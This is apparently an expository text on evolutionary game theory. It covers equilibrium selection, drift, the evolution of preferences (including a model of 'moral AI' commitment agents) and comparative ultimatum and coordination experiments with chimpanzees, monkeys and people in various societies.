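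In a game, fitness depends on what the others do. Modellers often write it as 1 − w + w × payoff, where w is the intensity of selection. If w is 0, the game has no effect on reproduction, and if w is 1, fitness equals the payoff. Write fᵢ for the fitness of the mutants and gᵢ for that of the residents when there are i mutants. The next change in the number of mutants is then gᵢ/fᵢ times as likely to be a loss as a gain. A single mutant takes over with probability

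1 / (1 + Σₖ (g₁/f₁)(g₂/f₂)…(gₖ/fₖ)),

where k runs from 1 to N − 1.

For a Stag Hunt with 20 players, this formula gives the following results. The last column assumes that mutations are equally likely in both directions and rare enough that each takeover attempt ends before the next begins.

| Selection intensity | A lone stag hunter takes over | A lone hare hunter takes over | Long-run time at all hare |
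|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 4.2% | 5.2% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 0.0025% | 7.0% | 99.96% |

If the game has little effect on reproduction, the population drifts between the equilibria and spends almost equal time at each. Its starting point still has no effect in the long run. It spends far more time at the hare equilibrium than at the other only when selection is strong.

The table also shows a limit of the ESS test. Both strategies pass it in a very large population, but in a population of 20, a lone hare hunter is more likely to take over than a neutral mutant, even though it starts with a lower payoff than the stag hunters. A lucky run of births can raise the number of hare hunters above the threshold, after which selection favours them.

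### Neutral drift in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

A population can leave some equilibria without any mutant ever being at a disadvantage. In 1987, Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum proved that no pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma if the players are likely enough to meet again. One reason is that, as in the begging game, a population can drift between strategies that differ only in their responses to moves nobody makes.

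Suppose each round has a 90 per cent chance of leading to another, so that partners play ten rounds on average. Using the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the average totals for the row player are:

| | Other plays tit-for-tat | Other always cooperates | Other always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| **Always cooperate** | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| **Always defect** | 14 | 50 | 10 |

A lone defector can't invade a population of tit-for-tat players. But unconditional cooperators earn 30 like everyone else, so their number can rise or fall by chance. Once they make up more than 44 per cent of the population, a rare defector averages more than 30 and spreads.

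Julián García and Matthijs van Veelen call this an indirect invasion, in which a neutral mutant allows another mutant to invade that could not have done so by itself. Mice had the same effect when they drifted into a population of Retaliators and allowed Prober-Retaliators to follow. García and van Veelen proved that when the players are likely enough to meet again, every equilibrium of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can be invaded indirectly.

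Cooperation can return even from the equilibrium in which everyone always defects. A mutant that defects in the first round and then copies its partner behaves just like a constant defector in that population, so it can spread by drift. Once such mutants exceed about 7 per cent of the population, a tit-for-tat player earns more than the defectors, because the mutants respond to its first cooperative move by cooperating. In García and van Veelen's simulations, populations repeatedly moved into and out of cooperation.

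This kind of drift does not require many simultaneous mistakes. In a Moran process with 100 tit-for-tat players, the descendants of one unconditional cooperator have about a 1 in 45 chance of reaching the 45 members they need. In a population twice as large, each mutant has half the chance of reaching the same share of the population, but mutants arise twice as often. Drift still takes longer in a larger population, but the wait grows far less steeply than it does in the Stag Hunt with simultaneous mistakes.

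Errors in carrying out a strategy can close some of these routes. If tit-for-tat players sometimes defect by accident, their partners' responses to defection start to affect their payoffs, and an unconditional cooperator is no longer neutral. Boyd showed in 1989 that some strategies can be evolutionarily stable when players make such errors. Drift therefore matters most when two strategies almost never face a situation in which they would act differently.

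### When the starting point stops mattering

To decide whether a population's starting point still matters, a researcher has to compare the time since it started with the time it would take to leave its present equilibrium by the fastest route. In a large population where everyone meets everyone, it may take millions of years for enough people to make simultaneous mistakes to move the population from hunting stag to hunting hare. The same population could change within months if people mainly respond to their neighbours. A researcher who knows only the payoffs cannot tell these cases apart.

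The direction of change also matters. In the group of 20 hunters with a 10 per cent mistake rate, starting at stag stops making a difference within weeks, and a group that starts at hare soon matches the long-run prediction. An analyst forecasting the group's behaviour next year could ignore its past. With 200 such hunters, the forecast would depend almost entirely on the starting equilibrium.

Even if chance erases the effect of a population's starting point, the long-run outcome can depend on preferences that formed outside the process being modelled. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) shows that a change in people's attitudes to risk can change which equilibrium is stochastically stable. *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (2026) considers a population of two groups with different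 attitudes to risk. Everyone would be better off if they all chose option A, but the groups need different amounts of reassurance before choosing it.

Suppose that 60 people in a population of 100 will choose A if at least 20 per cent do, while the other 40 will choose it only if at least 90 per cent do. The population can then settle into a split, with the bolder group choosing A and the more cautious group choosing B. It takes about 10 mistakes to move the population from all A to this split, and about 20 to move it there from all B. Leaving the split takes about 30 mistakes to reach all A and 40 to reach all B, so the split is the only stochastically stable state. In the long run, the population will spend nearly all its time divided, whatever its members chose at the start. This division results from attitudes to risk that the model takes as given.

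## How preferences themselves evolve

When critics say that equilibrium analysis leaves out the past, they mean things like attitudes to risk. The standard reply is that the payoffs already include whatever the agents care about. In the earlier example of players ashamed to exploit a cooperator, the analyst subtracted the shame from their payoffs.

The reply is right about the calculation, but it implies that the analysis cannot explain the payoffs themselves. An analyst who sees two people cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma for money may infer that they dislike cheating and add that dislike to the payoff table. The table then fits their cooperation because the analyst worked backwards from it. This method gives no payoffs for agents whose choices nobody has observed, such as people from an unfamiliar society. Alger and Weibull (2018) point out in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*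 that the predictive power of economics depends largely on what economists assume about motivation. For example, a worker who cares about fairness may refuse an unfair pay rise that a purely self-interested worker would take.

### Selection on preferences

In 1992, Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed a way to explain preferences instead of assuming them, which economists now call the indirect evolutionary approach. In the models described so far, agents inherit or copy strategies. In Güth and Yaari's approach they inherit or copy preferences, and choose their own strategies. The process has three steps:

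1. People play an equilibrium of the game defined by their preferences.
2. The material results of that play, such as food or money, determine each person's fitness.
3. Preferences whose holders have higher average fitness become more common, and the process repeats.

Each outcome has two payoffs. Utility guides the choice, and fitness determines how many people will have the same preferences later. The two can differ, because a person may enjoy something that lowers their fitness. Berninghaus, Güth and Kliemt place the approach between pure rational choice, which leaves out selection, and direct evolution, in which agents do not make choices.

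Preferences can pass from parents to children genetically, but Huck and Oechssler (1998), in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations*, note that children also model their values on those of parents or peers. People often reject unfair offers in experiments, and Huck and Oechssler wanted to know why anyone would develop a preference for doing so.

### Refusing a bad offer

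Consider a small version of the ultimatum game. A proposer divides 10 units with a responder and can offer either an equal split or a split of 8 for the proposer and 2 for the responder. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. Some responders, the accepters, care only about their own share and take any offer. Others, the rejecters, resent the unequal split so much that they would rather have nothing. The responder's fitness depends on what the proposer knows:

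| | Proposer knows the responder's type | Types hidden, rejecters rare |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepter** | 2 | 2 |
| **Rejecter** | 5 | 0 |

If a proposer knows that the responder will reject an offer of 2, the proposer offers 5, since getting 5 is better than getting nothing. The rejecter never has to carry out the threat, so it loses nothing by resenting low offers and gains 3 extra units. An accepter could also threaten to reject 2, but the proposer wouldn't believe it, because the accepter would lose 2 units by carrying out the threat. Rejecters therefore spread when proposers can see responders' preferences.

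Proposers who cannot tell accepters from rejecters offer everyone 2 when rejecters are rare. Accepters take it and rejecters get nothing, so rejecters die out. But if a share q of responders are rejecters, an 8/2 offer earns the proposer 8(1 − q) on average, which is less than the 5 from a 5/5 offer when q is above three eighths. Above that share, proposers offer everyone 5, both types of responder earn the same, and nothing selects against rejecters. A large population that starts with 50 per cent rejecters can therefore keep its fair offers, while one that starts with 30 per cent loses them. Even the first population can lose them if the share of rejecters drifts below three eighths by chance.

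Huck and Oechssler found that hidden rejecters can spread even when they start out rare, if groups are small enough. Suppose four people each play both roles with each of the other three, and one of the four is a rejecter. Every proposer offers to keep 8 and give the responder 2. The rejecter gets 8 from each of three accepters, for a total of 24. Each accepter gets 8 from only two people, because the rejecter refuses, and 2 from each of three proposers, for a total of 22. Refusing lowers the rejecter's own total by 6 but lowers each accepter's total by 8.

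In a group of six, the rejecter would earn 40 and each accepter 42. In general, when the choice is between 5/5 and 8/2, rejecters do better in groups of fewer than five. The limit rises as the unfair offer gets smaller, because a responder who refuses a very small share gives up almost nothing. If the proposer kept 9.99 and offered 0.01, rejecters would have the advantage in any group of fewer than a thousand.

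Huck and Oechssler suggest that the small-group case may be the relevant one if people evolved to live in small groups. People with this resentment would act on it even where it no longer benefits them, such as with a stranger they will never meet again. An analyst could include the resentment in the payoff table for that encounter, but the encounter itself would not explain why people feel it.

### When others can see what you want

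*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) explains that a preference can affect its holder's fitness in two ways. It changes what the holder does and, if others know about it, how they respond. Departing from self-interest usually lowers fitness through the first effect, so the second has to make up for the loss. Business owners can use the second effect deliberately. A firm that competes with rivals on output can earn more profit by publicly rewarding its manager for sales as well as profit, because this commits the manager to produce more and rivals respond by producing less.

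If people cannot see one another's preferences and partners meet at random in a large population, only the first route remains. In *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001) found that selfish preferences, meaning preferences for one's own material payoff alone, are then stable in a large set of environments. When people interact in subgroups and can see one another's preferences, selfish preferences can lose to preferences that take other people's payoffs into account.

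Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya generalised this contrast in 2007. As Wang and Wu (2023) summarise it in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, only efficient outcomes, those with the highest total payoff, can survive when preferences are perfectly visible, while self-interested behaviour is robust when preferences are completely hidden. These results also hold when preferences are almost perfectly visible or almost completely hidden, respectively.

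The Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 shows why efficient behaviour does better when agents can see each other's preferences. In a population of defectors, everyone earns 1. Suppose a few newcomers prefer to cooperate with people like themselves and defect against everyone else. If they can recognise one another, they earn 1 against the residents and 3 with each other, so they do better on average and spread. If they can't, they have to treat every partner alike, and any cooperation loses them more than it gains.

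The results for hidden preferences partly justify leaving out agents' formative history. In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2013) showed that an evolutionarily stable strategy is also what rational people would play if selection acted on hidden preferences. A biologist who assumes inherited behaviour and an economist who assumes rational choice can therefore predict the same play. *Smart Transformations* (2015) even says that the indirect approach with hidden preferences "leads to no new results", at least for a single game.

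That qualification matters because people take the same preferences into many games. *Smart Transformations* therefore compares preferences by their average success across a class of games. A taste for revenge might help people in bargaining but hurt them in trade, so whether it spreads would depend on how often they do each, which analysing either game alone could not show. The result for hidden preferences also applies to people playing the game in which their preferences evolved, and may not hold in a new one.

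### Meeting one's own kind

Alger and Weibull kept preferences hidden but dropped the assumption that agents meet at random. Their measure of assortment, σ, is the chance that a resident meets a resident minus the chance that a mutant meets a resident, when mutants are very rare. Since residents then meet almost only residents, σ is in effect the chance that a mutant meets another mutant. It is 0 when partners meet at random and 1 when mutants meet only one another.

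For siblings, σ is one half if each child takes its values from one parent, chosen at random. A child with a rare new value probably has one parent who holds it, and a sibling has an even chance of taking its values from the same parent. Assortment can also arise without kinship. In one of Alger and Weibull's examples, business students graduate in classes of 100, and half of them later form partnerships with classmates. If a teacher changes the ethics of 40 students in one class, each of them has about a 20 per cent chance of having a partner with the same new ethics, so σ is about 0.2.

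Now suppose residents play strategy x and a rare mutant plays y. Writing π(y, x) for the fitness from playing y against x, the mutant's average fitness is

(1 − σ)π(y, x) + σπ(y, y).

Alger and Weibull define a family of preferences with the same form. A person they call *Homo moralis* plays x against a partner's y to maximise

u(x, y) = (1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x),

where κ, the degree of morality, runs from 0 to 1. The first term is the person's own material payoff. The second is what the person would get if everyone acted the same way, an idea close to Immanuel Kant's rule that people should act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. Someone with κ = 0 is purely selfish, and someone with κ = 1 does whatever would be best if others did likewise.

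Evolution favours a degree of morality equal to the index of assortment, κ = σ. Residents with this degree of morality already choose the strategy that would give a rare mutant the highest average fitness, so a mutant who does anything else has lower average fitness. The proof of stability requires the residents' best reply to be unique. It also covers only mutants who behave differently from residents, since mutants with other preferences who behave the same way would be equally fit.

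In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the moral term favours cooperation by 2, because universal cooperation yields 3 and universal defection yields 1. Defecting against a cooperator adds 2 to material payoff, so cooperating is at least as good if 2κ ≥ 2(1 − κ), or κ ≥ 1/2. Defecting against a defector adds only 1, so cooperating is at least as good if 2κ ≥ 1 − κ, or κ ≥ 1/3. A person with κ between 1/3 and 1/2 would cooperate with a defector but defect against a cooperator, because cooperating with a defector gives up less material payoff.

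These thresholds assume that people cannot randomise between actions. If they can, equilibrium play among people with the same κ changes more gradually as κ rises. They always defect up to κ = 1/4, cooperate with probability (4κ − 1)/(1 + κ) between 1/4 and 2/3, and always cooperate from κ = 2/3. Siblings with κ = 1/2 would cooperate two thirds of the time, while the business partners with κ = 0.2 would always defect, as selfish people do. In the Hawk-Dove game with V = 2 and C = 4, siblings would play Hawk one sixth of the time instead of half.

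Morality of this kind differs from altruism, which gives weight to the partner's payoff. In an example that Alger and Weibull credit to Ariel Rubinstein, two players earn nothing if they choose the same action. If they choose different actions, the one who plays A gets 2 and the one who plays B gets 1. In a country where everybody plays A, everyone gets nothing. A selfish visitor would play B, earning 1 and giving the host 2. A visitor with κ = 1 would play each action half the time, because that rule would give the best result if everyone followed it, but the host would then get only 1 on average, less than with the selfish visitor.

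If Alger and Weibull are right, a single number, σ, can summarise much of a population's formative history. It measures how much more often than chance a new type met its own kind, so an analyst need not know every encounter among the population's ancestors. People could also have a higher degree of morality in the family than in the market. However, the relevant σ is the one that prevailed while the preferences were evolving. If people have recently moved from villages to cities, their behaviour may still reflect whom their ancestors met, and measuring today's assortment would give the wrong σ.

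A single number may also not be enough to describe evolved preferences. Alger, Weibull and Lehmann (2020) modelled populations divided into groups and found that, in material terms, people act as if they combined self-interest and the Kantian motive with a direct concern about other group members' payoffs.

### Mimics

Assortment can favour moral preferences even when others can't observe them. The explanation of the rejecters' success in large populations is less robust, because it requires proposers to recognise them. Huck and Oechssler doubt that people usually can, since every responder would like to be taken for a rejecter. An accepter who pretends to be resentful receives 5 from proposers who believe it, and can still accept 2 from those who don't.

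The cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma face the same problem. If they recognise one another by some sign, a selfish person who displays it earns 5 from each of them, while they earn 3 from each other. As mimics multiply, people can rely less on the sign to decide whether to cooperate.

Robert Frank argued in 1987 that a conscience could be an advantage if other people could detect it, even imperfectly, but he recognised that selfish people might imitate the signs. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, describe a stronger version of this objection by Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson, who argued that successful signals attract mimics and may lead to an endless cycle of new signals and new mimics. A theory that assumes preferences are visible leaves out this contest. Heller and Mohlin, in *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020), therefore let the abilities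 to detect preferences and to deceive others about them evolve together with the preferences.

### Choosing a partner

People can also avoid exploitation by leaving a bad partner. In the latest version of their paper, from August 2026, Wang and Wu let people choose whom they play with, so assortment results from their preferences instead of being fixed in advance. They look for stable outcomes, in which partners keep to self-enforcing agreements and no two people would both gain by leaving their partners for each other.

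Neither pure selfishness nor a pure concern for the total payoff is sure to succeed in their model. Selfish pairs can get stuck in inefficient equilibria, such as mutual defection. People who care only about the total can end up with too small a share, because someone who is equally happy with a 9/1 split and a 5/5 split has no reason to leave a partner who takes 9.

Wang and Wu identify a type, which they call parochial efficient, that does at least as well as any competitor. People of this type value only partnerships with their own type, and within them they maximise the total payoff. If types are visible, these people pair up with one another and play efficiently.

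More surprisingly, parochial people also succeed when types are hidden and people can see only public labels, which may or may not be informative. An ordinary person invited to leave a partner has to worry that the stranger is an impostor who will break the agreement. A parochial person matched with another type already gets no utility from the partnership, so an impostor can't make things worse, and parochial people keep looking for one another. In every stable outcome, partners share the same label, and play is efficient within any label that might include parochial people.

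This partly answers the objection about mimics, but it depends on people being able to search, talk and change partners without losing time or effort. If finding a new partner took months, a parochial person could spend most of that time partnered with other types. Wang and Wu describe the stable outcomes but explain only informally how a population would reach one.

Wang and Wu also report two related results by Avataneo and colleagues. The first, from 2025, concerns Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account that traces moral judgement to five basic principles. The result is that these principles generally span the set of stable preferences when people meet at random and can see each other's types. The second, from 2026, is that when preferences can depend on the partner's type, evolution favours treating everyone alike if people are unlikely to meet the same partner again, and distinguishing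 between types if repeated meetings are likely.

### A commitment that selects against its users

Ao and Wu consider a signal that selfish people can copy only by giving up the option to defect. In their model, people play a Prisoner's Dilemma through AI agents, and each player can see which kind of agent the other is using. The signal is using a "moral AI", which can only cooperate, while an unconstrained AI lets its user choose.

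Some people in the model are conditional cooperators, who get extra utility from mutual cooperation. The rest are selfish, and nobody can tell who is who. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and an extra utility of 3, a conditional cooperator is willing to cooperate only if the partner has at least a one-half probability of cooperating. If 30 per cent of the population are conditional cooperators and there is no AI, everyone therefore defects. All earn a fitness of 1, so the share of conditional cooperators stays at 30 per cent.

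The moral AI makes some cooperation possible. A conditional cooperator who sees that her partner must cooperate prefers to cooperate too, since mutual cooperation is worth 6 to her and exploiting the partner only 5. In equilibrium, about 53 per cent of conditional cooperators adopt the moral AI. The others remain free to cooperate with the moral AI's users and defect against everyone else. Selfish people use the unconstrained AI and exploit the moral AI's users.

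Everyone earns more than 1 on average, but the selfish gain the most. Their average fitness is 1.64, compared with about 1.10 for conditional cooperators, so the share of conditional cooperators falls. When it reaches one sixth, even they no longer benefit from adopting the moral AI. The technology falls out of use and everyone defects again. Behaviour is the same as before the moral AI arrived, but the share of conditional cooperators has fallen from 30 to 17 per cent.

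Ao and Wu's result depends on people having to play with whomever they meet. If they can refuse, there is an equilibrium in which both types adopt the moral AI and decline to deal with anyone who hasn't. Both types then earn the same, and selection against conditional cooperators stops. In other equilibria of the same game, selection still favours the selfish.

### Equilibrium one level up

The indirect approach explains payoffs that standard analysis takes as given, but it relies on equilibrium twice. It assumes that people play an equilibrium given their preferences, and it requires those preferences to resist rare mutants. In their 2018 survey, Alger and Weibull defend the first assumption by noting that the theory requires only that mutants do not do better when a population is in equilibrium, not that the population always be in one. The usual justification is that people adjust their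 behaviour much faster than their preferences change.

How quickly proposers adjust their offers can decide which offer prevails. Huck and Oechssler argue that the unfair 8/2 offer prevails, even in small groups, if people inherit fixed strategies instead of preferences. People who accept anything can drift into a population that makes fair offers, and proposers who offer 8/2 then do well. Fair offers return only if rejecters become common and a further mutation produces someone who offers 5/5. When people inherit preferences, that mutation isn't needed, because every proposer switches to 5/5 as soon as there are enough rejecters. Real people probably fall somewhere in between, since they can notice that their offers are failing but may take a while.

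The problem of equilibrium selection also arises when preferences evolve. In Ao and Wu's model with refusal, the same preferences and technology allow one equilibrium that protects conditional cooperators and others that favour the selfish. Which preferences survive then depends on which equilibrium people play, and that may depend on their starting point or on chance.

Like a strategy, a preference that can persist once it is common may be unable to spread when it is rare. The hidden rejecters' preference in a large population is an example. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel argue in *The dynamic evolution of preferences* that predictions require an explicit model of how the distribution of preferences changes.

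The approach avoids an endless regress because the final payoffs are numbers of offspring or imitators, not anyone's attitudes. But modelers still have to assume which preferences can arise. To prove that certain preferences are unstable, Alger and Weibull assume that, for every possible strategy, a mutant who always plays it could appear. If the right mutant has never appeared, a population can keep preferences that would otherwise have died out.

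## Experiments with different species in the same game

Huck and Oechssler's model shows how people could have evolved a resentment of unfair offers. Whether and when they did is a question about human evolutionary history. If chimpanzees share the resentment, it may have evolved before the human and chimpanzee lineages separated, roughly six million years ago. Otherwise, it may have evolved since then.

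Researchers have looked for answers by giving the same game to several species, but they can observe only the players' choices. Two species can choose differently because they have different preferences, because one hasn't understood the task, or because one has learned more from playing.

### Chimpanzees and the ultimatum game

Jensen, Call and Tomasello (2007), in *Chimpanzees Are Rational Maximizers in an Ultimatum Game*, tested 11 chimpanzees in Leipzig. Two animals sat in adjoining cages in front of two sliding trays, each holding one dish of raisins for the proposer and another for the responder. The proposer chose a tray and pulled it halfway. The responder could then pull it the rest of the way, so that both could eat, or leave it for a minute, in which case neither got anything.

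One tray always offered 8 raisins to the proposer and 2 to the responder. The other varied:

| Alternative to 8/2 | Proposers chose 8/2 | Responders rejected 8/2 | Responders rejected the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | 75% | 2 of 39 | 0 of 13 |
| 2/8 | 87% | 3 of 45 | 0 of 7 |
| 8/2 | 100% | 6 of 53 | – |
| 10/0 | 54% | 4 of 29 | 11 of 25 |

If responders care only about their own raisins, they should accept any offer above zero, and a selfish proposer should then choose 8/2 over 5/5 or 2/8. The chimpanzee responders behaved almost as predicted. In an earlier study of the same four games, people rejected 8/2 most often when the proposer could have offered 5/5, and hardly ever when the alternative was 10/0. The chimpanzees' rejection rates did not differ significantly between the games, and the slight trend was in the opposite direction.

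Confusion about the task probably doesn't explain the responders' behaviour. In separate trials, chimpanzees that could walk round to the partner's cage and eat from the partner's dish usually chose the tray with more food on that side, so they could see what a partner stood to gain. Responders also showed little sign of anger, with displays or tantrums in under 2 per cent of trials, compared with 40 per cent of the time in an earlier experiment where the same animals lost food they already had.

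The phrase "rational maximizers" fits the proposers less well. At the rejection rates in the table, a 10/0 offer earned the proposer 5.6 raisins on average and an 8/2 offer earned 6.9, yet proposers chose 10/0 almost half the time. In separate tests, they also failed to distinguish these two offers. As Jensen and colleagues point out, chimpanzees can easily tell two pieces of food from none, so the proposers were probably not looking at the responder's dish.

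Even the responders' choices don't fully reveal their preferences. A chimpanzee that accepts 2 raisins may not mind the unequal split, or may mind it but want the raisins more. Rejecting a 10/0 offer isn't clear evidence of even mild resentment, because a responder has no reason to pull a tray that holds nothing for it, whatever it feels about the proposer.

In 2013, Darby Proctor and colleagues reported the opposite result. According to National Geographic, they concluded that humans and chimpanzees have similar preferences about dividing rewards, which suggested that the human sense of fairness has a long evolutionary history. Their proposers chose between tokens that represented different divisions, and the partner had to accept the chosen token before either could eat. Proctor's group argued that this design, unlike earlier ones, made the animals pay attention to each other. Jensen's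 group replied that the responders were still behaving like rational maximizers.

The two groups partly studied different players. A proposer may make a fair offer out of concern for the partner or fear of a refusal, so a fair offer is weaker evidence of a sense of fairness than a responder giving up food by refusing an offer.

Later experiments gave proposers a selfish reason to be generous. In *Chimpanzees and bonobos use social leverage in an ultimatum game* (Sánchez-Amaro and Rossano, 2021), some responders could take an alternative instead of accepting the offer. Proposers of both species then tended to make fairer offers, and responders used their alternatives to reject unequal ones. Purely selfish players would do the same, since a responder who can get 4 elsewhere should refuse 2. In *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game* (Sánchez-Amaro, Maurits and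 Haun, 2024), two proposers competed for a responder who could accept only one of them, and the chimpanzees raised their offers over successive trials. Chimpanzee proposers can therefore adjust their offers to the responder's options when those options affect their own payoff.

### Ultimatum offers across human societies

Claims about how "humans" play the ultimatum game long rested almost entirely on university students, who usually offer 40 to 50 per cent. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*, took the game to 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. In total, 564 pairs played once, anonymously, for at least a day's wages. The results for six of the societies show how widely people differed:

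| Society | Average offer | All offers rejected | Offers of 20% or less rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aché, Paraguay | 48% | 0 of 51 | 0 of 2 |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 43% | 8 of 30 | 1 of 1 |
| Tsimane, Bolivia | 37% | 0 of 70 | 0 of 5 |
| Hadza, Tanzania | 33% | 13 of 55 | 9 of 21 |
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 | 1 of 10 |
| Quichua, Ecuador | 25% | 0 of 14 | 0 of 3 |

Almost half the offers to Tsimane responders were 30 per cent or less, and they accepted every one. If Jensen and colleagues had compared their chimpanzees with Tsimane responders instead of students, they would have found little difference between the species' responders. The proposers would still have differed, because people did not commonly offer the smallest possible amount in any of the 15 societies.

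High offers might still be selfish if proposers expected responders to reject low ones. Henrich and colleagues therefore used the rejections in each society to estimate which offer would have earned proposers the most. In about half of the societies where they could make this estimate, the average offer was clearly higher. Ordinary risk aversion was not a plausible explanation, because even the Shona of Zimbabwe, the least extreme of the more generous groups, would have had to value a 50% chance of keeping nine dollars at only four cents. But proposers who were unsure what responders would accept, and assumed the worst, could have made offers this high for selfish reasons.

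The dictator game removes this ambiguity because the responder can't refuse. The Orma of Kenya gave 31 per cent on average, compared with 44 per cent in the ultimatum game. The Hadza gave 20 per cent compared with 33, and the Tsimane 32 per cent compared with 37. Fear of rejection can therefore explain only part of their ultimatum offers, and the rest must have another source, such as a preference for sharing or concern about what the experimenter would think.

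Many of the differences between groups probably do not come from genetic ancestry. In the Ecuadorian village of Conambo, Achuar and Quichua people often intermarry, but Achuar proposers offered 43 per cent and Quichua proposers 25 per cent. The experimenter had paired the two groups at random, so proposers from both faced the same chance of rejection. Hadza in the largest camp offered 40 per cent and those in smaller camps 27 per cent, although people move freely between camps. The Au and their neighbours the Gnau cannot understand each other's languages, yet both often rejected offers of more than half, which is unusual.

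Two features of a society accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in average offers. One was how far people's livelihoods depended on cooperating with non-relatives. The other was a combined measure of market involvement, settlement size and political complexity. Age, sex, education and relative wealth did not consistently predict an individual's offer. Henrich and colleagues could not tell whether markets make people generous or generous people find it easier to trade.

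Some players' behaviour resembled local customs. Among the Au and Gnau, accepting a large gift obligates the receiver, which may be why they refused generous offers. The Orma recognised a game about contributing to a common fund as their own *harambee*, a collection for projects such as schools. Richer Orma gave more to the fund, as they do in a real harambee, but did not make higher ultimatum offers. If people apply a rule from a familiar situation, an analyst cannot infer a general taste for fairness from one game and add it to the payoffs of another.

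Henrich and colleagues suggest that humans inherit a capacity to learn the preferences that suit the society they grow up in, and that societies with different pasts have settled at different equilibria. If so, a society's population history is part of its members' formative history. Experiments in the United States are consistent with learning, since young children play rather selfishly and concern for fairness develops over the first two decades of life.

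### A coordination game for three primates

Partners in a coordination game gain from the same outcome, so differences in fairness should matter less. Brosnan, Parrish and colleagues (2011), in *Comparative Economics*, gave capuchin monkeys, chimpanzees and people a version of the Stag Hunt. Each player returned one of two tokens and immediately received fruit or, in the human case, coins or dollar bills. The payoffs to the row player were:

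| | Other returns Stag | Other returns Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4 | 0 |
| **Hare** | 1 | 1 |

As in the earlier Stag Hunt, mutual Stag and mutual Hare are both strict equilibria. Brosnan and colleagues call mutual Hare risk dominant because Hare guarantees a reward. Under Harsanyi and Selten's criterion, however, mutual Stag, which also gives the larger reward, is risk dominant here because Stag is the better choice whenever the partner plays it more than a quarter of the time.

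People in such experiments usually get instructions and a payoff table, which animals can't use. Brosnan and colleagues removed this advantage by telling the human players almost nothing about the game, so every species had to discover the payoffs by playing.

Only one of six capuchin pairs returned Stag together more often than expected by chance. None of the ten chimpanzee pairs at a centre in Texas did. Six of those ten pairs learned to match tokens, but they showed no preference for the token that brought four times the reward. At a centre in Georgia, two of four pairs favoured mutual Stag. Both still favoured it when the experimenters introduced new tokens, and one kept choosing it on 99 per cent of trials after a barrier hid the partner's choice.

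People did only slightly better. Of 26 pairs, 5 played mutual Stag on at least three quarters of their 40 trials, while 10 settled on mutual Hare. Eight pairs never played Stag together, so they never found out that doing so paid each player a dollar instead of 25 cents.

These failures are better evidence of how players explore an unfamiliar task than of what they prefer, because nearly any player would rather have four rewards than one. The two groups of chimpanzees differed from each other about as much as chimpanzees differed from people. The successful Georgia pair had grown up with cognitive training and were used to tasks involving tokens. If Brosnan and colleagues had tested only the Texas animals, they might have concluded that chimpanzees can't find the better equilibrium.

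Later work suggests that species can reach the same equilibrium in different ways. *Some dogs can find the payoff-dominant outcome in the Assurance game* summarises studies in which capuchins coordinated by copying a partner's visible choice and failed when they couldn't see it, while rhesus macaques coordinated either way. Squirrel monkeys, which rarely cooperate in the wild, did not find the payoff-dominant outcome. Brosnan, Wilson and Beran (2011), in *Old World Monkeys are More Similar to Humans than New World Monkeys*, concluded that no single mechanism drives coordination across the primates. Results for the same species can also change with the procedure. In *Anything for a cheerio*, brown capuchins coordinated consistently despite unequal payoffs.

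### Chimpanzees that played closer to equilibrium than people

Brosnan and colleagues had expected people to do best. In *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions*, Martin, Bhui and colleagues (2014) found the reverse in a game of pure competition. Two players each pressed Left or Right on a touch panel. The Matcher won if their choices were the same, and the Mismatcher won if they differed.

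The only equilibrium is mixed, and changing one player's payoffs changes only the other player's predicted behaviour. Suppose the Matcher gets three times as much for matching on Left as for matching on Right. The Matcher is willing to mix only if the two options earn the same on average, which requires the Mismatcher to choose Right 75 per cent of the time. The Mismatcher's payoffs are the same for both sides, so the Matcher must still choose each side half the time. If it chose Left more often, the Mismatcher would respond by choosing Right, and the Matcher would no longer win on Left.

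In three games with different payoffs for the Matcher, the theory predicted that Mismatchers would choose Right 50, 75 and 80 per cent of the time. The chimpanzees chose it 50, 73 and 79 per cent of the time, and the Matchers chose each side about half the time. Two groups of people, one in Japan and one in Bossou, Guinea, played the third game. Their choices were on average about 13 percentage points from the prediction, compared with 2 for the chimpanzees. The chimpanzees had played many more rounds, but the gap remained when the researchers counted only the chimpanzees' first 400 trials, the same number that people played.

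The most direct explanation is a difference in learning. Martin and colleagues fitted a model in which players respond to an opponent's recent choices, and found that chimpanzees adjusted more strongly than people. This analysis left out a quarter of the chimpanzee sessions, in which an animal pressed mainly one side. Average frequencies can hide this kind of play. If one chimpanzee always presses Left and another always presses Right, they average 50 per cent between them, even though either would be easy to beat.

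Martin and colleagues offer an evolutionary explanation. Competition for rank is important in chimpanzee societies, and human ancestors may have lost some skill at tracking patterns as their brains specialised in language. But the chimpanzees also had long experience with touch panels, and each played against its own mother or offspring, while the people played strangers. Martin and colleagues argue that kinship should have made the chimpanzees less competitive. They also argue that motivation can't explain the gap, because the unpaid Japanese group and the highly paid Bossou group played alike. They accept that the procedures must be more closely matched to establish a difference between the species.

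### Risk and diet

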